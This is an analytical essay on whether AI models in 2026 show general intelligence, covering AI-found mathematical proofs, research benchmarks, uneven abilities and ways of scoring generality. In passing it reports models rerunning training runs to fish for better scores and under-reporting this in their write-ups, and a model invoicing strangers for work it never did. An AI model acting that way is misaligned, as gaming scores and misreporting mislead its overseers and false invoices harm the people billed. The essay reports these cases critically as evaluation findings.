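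A more serious objection is that human discoveries took many people a long time. Some 3,500 years separate the surviving mathematics of Babylonian scribes from the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. The scribes' brains were presumably as good as Newton's, so most of the difference came from notation, instruments and the work of everyone in between. No human before the seventeenth century invented calculus either, so a single model's failure to invent it in a week would not show that the model is less intelligent than a person.

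This changes what a fair trial would involve, but it does not refute Byrnes, because he is talking about groups. Ten thousand copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of human work in a year. The copies would also need feedback from the world. Nobody taught the first farmers, but their crops failed when they were wrong. Nobody has run a trial on this scale with AI models, so Byrnes's confident claim that they would fail is a forecast, as his critic fairly objected.

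Requiring every general intelligence to be able to rebuild science from nothing also seems too strict. A system that mastered most new fields after modest experience should count as generally intelligent even if it needed a library to start from, as every scientist does. Success in Byrnes's trial would be overwhelming evidence of general intelligence, but failure would be much weaker evidence against it.

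### Go without human games

In board games, machines have already invented knowledge without human examples. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned from records of human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, released in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. A professional who played 1,000 games a year would need 4,900 years to play as many. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days. AlphaZero, the next program, also applied the approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and its chess training took 44 million games.

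AlphaGo Zero has a network that takes a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the next search, so the program keeps producing examples slightly above the network's own level and can learn from those instead of the expert games that would normally be used.

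This works because Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a definite result. The program can use the rules to work out which moves are legal and what position each one leads to, so it can look ahead without error. It can easily play millions of games in the simulator, and a practice game is exactly like a real one. Every game ends with a winner, so nobody has to judge the play. Because both players are equally strong, each wins about half its games, even at the start, when every move is random. A program new to theorem-proving doesn't have such frequent successes to learn from.

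AlphaGo Zero rediscovered opening sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them in favor of others. It was slow to learn the "ladder", in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, although this is one of the first things people teach beginners. It found new solutions to the problem it was given, winning at Go, but it could not have chosen another problem. So a machine can invent without a teacher and still be narrow. AlphaGo Zero was also not sample-efficient, since it played millions of games to learn a single skill. Byrnes's argument requires this kind of invention across many fields, most of which have no simulator.

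### Mathematics with a proof checker

The proof checker Lean gives mathematics exact rules and a definite result, but it doesn't give a model an easy first success, because random steps will practically never prove a hard theorem. Models overcome this by using what they have learned from the mathematical literature. The AI proofs of 2026 therefore did not start from scratch in Byrnes's sense, though this doesn't settle how inventive they are.

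OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has the clearest claim to a new construction. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives, so no fast algorithm can do it unless every problem in NP has one too. Hardness proofs often rewrite each possible answer in a highly redundant code, so that reading a few symbols is enough to catch most wrong answers. Specialists have a stock of such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction that she called "alien craziness".

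Moshkovitz gave this first impression on the night of the release, but she knows better than almost anyone which codes people had tried. She was less impressed with the writing. The paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results, and she could not read it without an AI's help. She still thinks a more natural proof may exist that uses a known code. The paper's proof has a Lean certificate, so people could know it was correct without understanding it.

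People supplied the conjecture, the earlier theorems and the general strategy of using codes and tests. They were also making progress themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. But people probably gave the AI little guidance during the work itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, all chosen by people, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%.

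The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved more human help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A specialist therefore steered at least the early work, but one participant's short account is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Measuring the effect of his guidance would require running the model again without it.

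Earlier AI work may also have helped. The Riemann Hypothesis says that certain zeros of Riemann's zeta function all lie on one line. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that these zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line. Before that, nobody had proved any fixed bound below 1/2, which follows almost directly from the definition.

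Claude's proof solved a stated problem in a way that nobody had found in 167 years. It is harder to tell whether it needed a new concept, because a Lean proof this long shows that the theorem is true without making clear which idea is essential. A 76,000-line version, which Rubinstein checked by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), should be easier to study. A construction becomes a concept when people start using it to think about other problems, and they have had only weeks to do this with the Riemann proof and two months with the new code.

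Some results contradicted what experts expected, which is hard to explain if models only repeat the consensus in their training data. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and Strassen's method takes about n^2.81. Many specialists were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, using a completely different approach from earlier records, and in November it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in his field.

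These proofs are strong evidence that current models can find new constructions. They provide little evidence about whether models can choose problems, because people posed all the problems that were solved. Moshkovitz imagines a future in which mathematics is heavenly for people with vision and creative ideas, and AI helps to check and implement those ideas. The results so far fit that division of labour, but nobody has shown that it will last.

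### Research without an exact check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. An experiment can give a good result by luck, and somebody has to decide whether the idea behind it is new and useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built InnovationEval to test whether a model can discover a new machine learning method under these conditions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

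One experiment started from a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the paper, each got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, implement it, test it and keep improving it.

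Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. The part of Sol's method that was within the rules achieved 15% at similar running times, apparently by copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns.

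This result is weaker evidence about invention than it first seems. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did not match its score either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short in a separate trial where it was given the paper's text. So implementing a known idea was part of the difficulty. SDPO is also a single successful paper, and researchers try many ideas that never become papers. A human team with the same instructions and 3,000 hours might have found nothing as good.

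Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton obtained a similar result with better-informed judges. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from Nature, describes their method, called shadow evaluation. The team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The papers' own authors then scored its work 2 out of 6 on one project and 1 out of 6 on the other.

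The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, caught its own fabrications and wrote a plausible literature review. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, as Opus 4.7 had done in the games of ARC-AGI-3, and did not revisit it when its method failed. Authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own, but the system also left much of its time and computing power unused, which is a fault regardless of the merit of its ideas.

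### Better than experts without inventing

Models do much better when the problem is fixed and every experiment gets a reliable score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did everyone's programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

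The main measure is a multiplier: the time the best expert on a task takes to reach a score, divided by the time the model takes. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it would typically take about 17 hours to match what the expert did in 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

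Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how inventive the work was. A language model with web access searched the literature and sorted 540 submissions by 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combined published parts, "Modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "Invented" ones contained a part that did not exist in the literature. None of the submissions was classed as Invented, and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, including failed experiments, contained no inventions either.

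The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Since the experts invented nothing in 40 hours of computing, the test cannot show that models are worse than people at inventing. It does show that a model can outperform good researchers by combining known methods well, which is how much useful research is done.

The experts still had one clear advantage. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The models in InnovationEval made a related mistake when they repeated runs to benefit from the variation.

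The models may also have depended on having a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is consistent with that, but it is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts used for comparison still had their scores.

### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal does not test how well models choose problems. Other researchers have tried to test this by comparing models' judgement with people's. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the model is probably better than chance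 and very probably worse than a researcher.

In *IdeaTaste*, six models read scientific literature with a 2025 cutoff and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but were far behind them on concrete approaches.

However, agreement with researchers is a flawed measure of invention, because an excellent proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly on *IdeaTaste* and might also score badly on *TASTE*. A survey in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) supports this concern. In it, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued probable ideas over novel ones.

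Evans also found, independently of those ratings, that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect on a disease, while people did so more freely. Models trained to reason explored a wider range of ideas than the others, however. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports the same weakness in a larger study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories. The agents' research was rigorous, but it was less novel than human work and still needed human guidance.

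### Keeping the discovery out of the training data

A model that writes down the equations of relativity may have worked them out or learned them from its training data. To find out whether it can make such a discovery itself, testers can remove the discovery from the training data and then ask for it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests giving an AI all scientific data up to 1905 and seeing whether it finds special relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes Demis Hassabis's version, in which the data stops in 1911 and the model has to find general relativity. A project called Machina Mirabilis has recently attempted such a test.

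Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has argued that language models cannot make such a leap. 冷眸 (2026) presents his paper to Chinese readers in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*. Zahavy grants that models are good at induction, which finds patterns in data, and at deduction, which draws conclusions from given axioms. But he thinks they have no mechanism for abduction, guessing a new axiom to explain something surprising. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly when Einstein set out to replace it, so a learner driven by prediction errors would have had little reason to change it. Einstein found his new principle by imagining what a person in a lift would feel. Zahavy concludes that a machine would need an interactive model of the physical world.

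But a learner can notice that two theories contradict each other. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, which special relativity rules out, and a model could find that contradiction from text alone. The proofs of 2026 also make it hard to claim that models cannot guess at all, because somebody has to think of a new code before deduction can show that it works. Zahavy's argument is stronger if we limit it to new axioms. The mathematical guesses stayed within accepted axioms, where Lean could check them, while a new principle of physics may have to wait years for an experiment.

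If the lift was the decisive step, training text up to 1911 would already include it, because Einstein published the idea in 1907. Testers would have to remove his papers as well. Later knowledge can also leak in through less obvious sources, such as a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks by asking a model trained on text up to that year about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that later text got in. Far less text survives from before 1913 than developers now use, so a model trained only on it will be weak in general. Its failure to discover relativity would be little evidence of what stronger models could do.

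Disguising a known discovery avoids the shortage of text, but only works as a test if the model can't recognise the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing explanations, such as Lorentz's aether and Einstein's relativity, and asked which one reinterpreted the facts rather than just patching the old theory. With the original names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. With the names replaced, it scored 48%, no better than guessing. It still recognised relativity every time, because one of the formulas revealed which theory it was. The model was small, so the result is more useful as a warning to testers than as evidence about frontier models.

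InnovationEval is a test of this kind. It uses a discovery made after a model's training ended, so it can test a frontier model at full strength, but only for a short time. By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, the newest models' training data already included SDPO, the discovery used in the test.

Another way to rule out memory is to test a system that was never trained on text. Case and Danger adapted their program, which solves ARC puzzles without a neural network, to look for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. It rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business using only sparse, noisy measurements. The program could not have memorized the equations, but its designers had supplied the language for writing them, so what it did is closer to combining known parts than to forming a concept.

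*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also proposes artificial worlds with hidden laws that no book describes. If a system could find simple theories there but not in the real world, the reason might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complex or too hard to test, rather than a flaw in the system.

### The invention gap

Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in the first quarter of 2027 and will target what its designers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The organisers said that frontier AI had shown in 2026 that it could work exhaustively through open problems once people had formalised them. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example and thought that the proof drew on the same abilities as the games of ARC-AGI-3, which are finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. On this view, the gap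 is between solving a problem that someone has already formalised and having the idea that makes it possible to formalise the problem.

The new test will have to judge ideas that its designers may not know themselves, a problem the earlier tests could avoid. In ARC-AGI-3, the designers knew the rules of each game and only had to check whether the player found them. If the new test's designers already know the idea that a task requires, the idea isn't new, and the model's training data may contain something like it. If they don't know it, they have no stored answer to compare with the model's idea. They could instead judge an idea by what it lets the model do, for example by how many fewer moves the model needs on later tasks. That would work for ideas that prove useful within the test, but it could miss ideas whose value is recognized much later, like those in Mendel's paper on peas, which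 went largely unnoticed for more than thirty years.

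## Why AI abilities are uneven

Current models have proved conjectures that mathematicians could not prove for decades, but in tests they mostly failed to come up with the ideas behind ordinary machine learning papers. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a model's abilities are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder.

The term goes back to a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes how 758 consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some developed a new product and planned its launch, through 18 smaller tasks. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Others analysed a business case that required combining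 a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it.

The researchers designed the business case to make GPT-4 fail, so it is poor evidence of how often the model failed. The more lasting finding is that many professionals could not tell when to distrust the AI. Gans (2026) builds on this point in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, arguing that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users can't predict where its errors cluster.

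Abilities can also be uneven within one kind of task. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where a larger model did worse than a smaller one, where more reasoning lowered accuracy, and where success collapsed as problems became more complex.

### Examples from late 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models learn unfamiliar games. But on a broad index of tests from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 53, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and only two points above Opus 5. A model can evidently be much better than another at learning unfamiliar games without being much better at other tasks.

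Astra also had the top score on GDP.pdf, a test in which models answer professional questions about long documents, but it was only 33.2%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), experts wrote about 13 criteria per document, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a third of the tasks, so some apparent weaknesses come from strict scoring.

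Running a business is a clearer weakness. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business started with $1,000, a bank account and a web browser, and that the models got no human help. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
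|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either, and nobody ran a human comparison. The models' behaviour in a similar trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), is harder to excuse. Seven models had $300 each and 72 hours, and they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Muse put itself to sleep for over 40 hours in a row.

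Models do much better in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and, after a simulated year of running a vending machine, had about $15,500 on average. It had to negotiate with suppliers, some of them dishonest, but the simulation provided the business idea and the customers.

### Five possible causes

Uneven training data is the simplest explanation. A model gets better at whatever it practices most, and that depends on what its data contain. Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treats training as dividing a limited amount of weight change among abilities. If a few abilities receive most of it, the gains must be uneven, and making the model larger will not necessarily even them out. To test whether data are the cause, researchers could compare a model's performance in a common programming language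 and a rare one. Automatic tests can check programs equally well in both, so a gap would point to data rather than a lack of checks.

A model can also have gaps in a basic skill because its training rarely required the full skill. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied a small network that learned to predict the next board in a sequence. The prediction depended on one of five sums over the current board and on what had happened on earlier boards. The network's ability to compute the sums was uneven, which partly explained why its predictions were uneven.

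Reinforcement learning is a second cause of uneven abilities, because developers can most easily reward tasks that software can check. Software can check a proof or test a program within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a business plan works. If this difference in checkability is the main cause, the performance gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks should be small before reinforcement learning and grow during it. If data are the main cause, most of the gap should exist beforehand. Researchers can test this with open models, since their developers often release versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

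Weak perception could make a model fail at a problem it could otherwise solve. A model that misjudges where two shapes touch will draw wrong conclusions however well it reasons. Testers can check for this by giving the model an accurate description of the scene in words. If it then succeeds, perception was the problem, and if it still fails, the cause is probably elsewhere. Some scenes, though, are hard to describe without giving away the answer.

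Lack of lasting memory should show up differently. A model without it may do well on its first day at a job but be no better on its hundredth, while a person would have improved. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests for this by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience. GPT-6 Astra, which came later, learns well within a session, but as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* puts it, "the learning dies with the run". If missing memory is the cause, giving a model a complete, searchable record of its earlier games should remove much of the weakness. A model that still didn't improve would have trouble drawing lessons from experience, not just storing it.

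The fifth possible cause is how people judge difficulty. Most people find it easy to recognise a face and hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but the multiplication takes a computer far less work. The abilities of any machine built differently from a brain will look uneven on a human scale of difficulty. If this is the main cause, AI abilities should look much more even when tasks are ranked by some other measure, such as the computation they require. Different models should also do badly on the same tasks.

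The evidence so far fits that second prediction. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found a similar order of strengths in all of them. Language and factual memory were among the strongest, while planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. However, the developers train their models on much of the same text, so uneven data would lead to this result too.

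These causes can work together. A model running a shop may have had few honest accounts of how shops fail in its training data, no practice with real customers, and no memory of last month's mistakes. Changing one cause at a time would show how much each contributes, but nobody has done this for a frontier model.

### A profile in ten parts

Measuring how uneven an AI's abilities are requires a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, in which psychologists group human mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities at up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

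| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 58 in their first version (October 2025), with one more point for working memory. They do not seem to have scored any later model. Their website still listed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 scores.

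The profile is therefore out of date, probably most of all for reasoning about new problems. GPT-5 missed three points in that area, one of them for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Models that can learn ARC-AGI-3's games would probably now earn that point.

The scale also doesn't show how far a model exceeds an educated adult, only where it falls short of one. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Claude would get the same 10 points even after helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

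The score of zero for long-term memory depends on what testers allow. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and search tools as "capability contortions", which hide a weakness by using a strength elsewhere to make up for it. This is reasonable if the aim is to test what the model itself can do. An employer might care only whether the whole system remembers last week's instructions, and a model with a good set of notes often would. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory doesn't settle such choices. Evaluators still have to decide how to treat memory, weight the abilities and combine the scores.

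### How an average hides a zero

Suppose two systems take tests of five abilities. One scores 60 on every test, and the other scores 100, 100, 60, 40 and 0. Both average 60, though the second completely lacks one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 in total with a zero for storing memories, and that it would suffer from a form of amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean:

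M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p).

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p determines how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to low scores. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores.

| p | Steady | Spiky |
|---|---|---|
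| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 46 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| −1 | 60 | 0 |

Fourati then averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On the first version of the ten-part profile, this gives GPT-5 a score of 24 instead of 58, and GPT-4 a score of 7 instead of 27.

The generalised mean exposes the missing ability but can exaggerate its importance. With a true zero, M(p) is 0 for every p from −1 to 0, so half the range contributes nothing. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and a zero in the tenth would get about 36. Fourati avoids exact zeros by substituting a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number he chooses. He reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, but it would be 39 if its memory score were 1 out of 100. Few testers could reliably distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 1.

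Fourati also argues that 24 is the more realistic figure because it is closer to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 scores of 10% to 18%. The closeness is probably a coincidence, since ARC puzzles don't test long-term memory, and models have since scored above 95% on them without any comparable breakthrough in memory. Publishing the whole profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, is more informative than choosing the best way to average it.

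### Generality apart from capability

Another approach is to ask whether a system reliably solves everything up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that it solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. Its spread is

S = √( 2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − Ψ² ),

and its generality is 1/S. Spread is zero if the system solves every problem up to some difficulty and none above it.

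Suppose three systems attempt problems with difficulties from 0 to 10. The first solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it. The second solves half the problems at every level. The third solves every problem harder than 5 and no others. All three have a capability of 5, but their spreads are 0, 5 and about 7.1, so their generality is infinite, 0.2 and 0.14. By this measure, a weak system can be perfectly general if it solves all the easy problems and no others. The measure therefore separates capability from generality, which the phrase "general intelligence" combines.

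The researchers who devised the measure gave 496 people 23 mazes each and found almost no correlation (0.03) between capability and generality. They also compared how well people and simple programs could continue a series of letters. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had a jagged profile on a small scale, solving some hard series but missing easy ones that followed other patterns.

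The result depends on the measure of difficulty, so this approach doesn't avoid the fifth possible cause of unevenness. If the horizontal axis shows how hard tasks are for humans, a model that proves great theorems but runs a shop badly has low generality. It might score much higher if the axis showed how much computation each task needs. The human scale seems right for judging whether a system can replace people across many jobs, but it may be misleading for understanding how the system works.

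### One factor behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which seems to contradict the claim that AI abilities are uneven. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as between those within a field (0.79).

Principal component analysis summarises such patterns by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible, then repeating this for the variation that remains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM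 Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models. In people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate when the sample includes both old and new models. This correlation doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than people. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) measured the effect of release date on 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing its effect reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to about 60%, which is still large. Several factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one factor did, though only with some prediction methods.

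The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component's share of the variation in scores on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. But this is weak evidence at most, because the later group had only four models, and with four models the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests were unrelated.

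A more basic limit is that a common factor describes differences among models, not the abilities of any one of them. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 50, 70 and 90 in law, and all score 0 at remembering the previous week's events. The mathematics and law scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor accounts for all the variation. The zeros don't affect the analysis because they are the same for every model, so a common factor can't reveal a weakness that all models share, however serious.

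The factor is still useful for prediction. A new model that does well on ten benchmarks will probably do well on an eleventh of a similar kind. But the factor doesn't explain why the scores are correlated. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical pattern in test scores from a single mental capacity that causes it, and psychologists have argued for over a century about whether the pattern in human scores has such a cause.

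### Are people any less uneven?

Uneven abilities alone can't show that a system lacks general intelligence, because people's abilities are uneven too. A heart surgeon who can't draft a will is still generally intelligent. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. A model might be worse than the specialist in every occupation and still do better than any one person across all of them.

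Human gaps, however, differ from those of current models in two ways. First, they are easier to predict. People know that a surgeon may be a poor lawyer, but few would expect her to send invoices for work she hadn't done. More importantly, she could probably have become a competent lawyer with a few years of study, so her weakness in law reflects how she spent her time rather than a limit on what she can learn. A model's weakness counts against its generality to the extent that it persists after the model has had experience that a capable person would have learned from.

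### General improvement or targeted training

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many separate abilities that rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

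The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and the models were from 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced the Lean-certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude's weakness in mathematics did not last. Outsiders can't tell whether general progress or special effort removed it.

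The ten-part profile is also mixed evidence. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score rose by 30 points, but the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. This suggests that progress in some areas doesn't automatically spread to the rest. However, at least some progress does spread. Claude Opus 4.6 could play many ARC-AGI-3 games with the right harness, although it was released before anyone could have trained it on most of them.

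Epoch AI suggests distinguishing between the two possibilities by finding an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data they haven't seen. A developer could run a cleaner test by leaving one field out of targeted training for one model generation and checking whether performance in that field improved anyway.

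In the contingent world, AI could still become very capable in nearly every commercially important field, but developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. Gaps would keep closing as long as revenue and investment covered the cost, and fields with few customers would fall further behind.

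## What evidence would show general competence

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, even though the model had just mastered its games.

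Brockman's main evidence was Astra's control of a computer, which he said often worked through forms and spreadsheets at superhuman speed. He also announced that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, agreed that AGI had arrived. In the remarks reporters quoted, neither man named a result that would count against the claim. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

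OpenAI's charter makes a claim that evidence could refute, since it requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But the main results table in the launch announcement compares Astra only with other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI also left GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, out of the launch materials. The company may have had a harmless reason, such as the test's age.

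ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well on efficiency, but 55 games with fixed rules and definite goals are a small sample of human skills. ARC Prize and OpenAI largely agreed about what Astra had done, and ARC Prize's president, Kamradt, praised the model in OpenAI's announcement, but the two organisations disagreed about how much the result proved.

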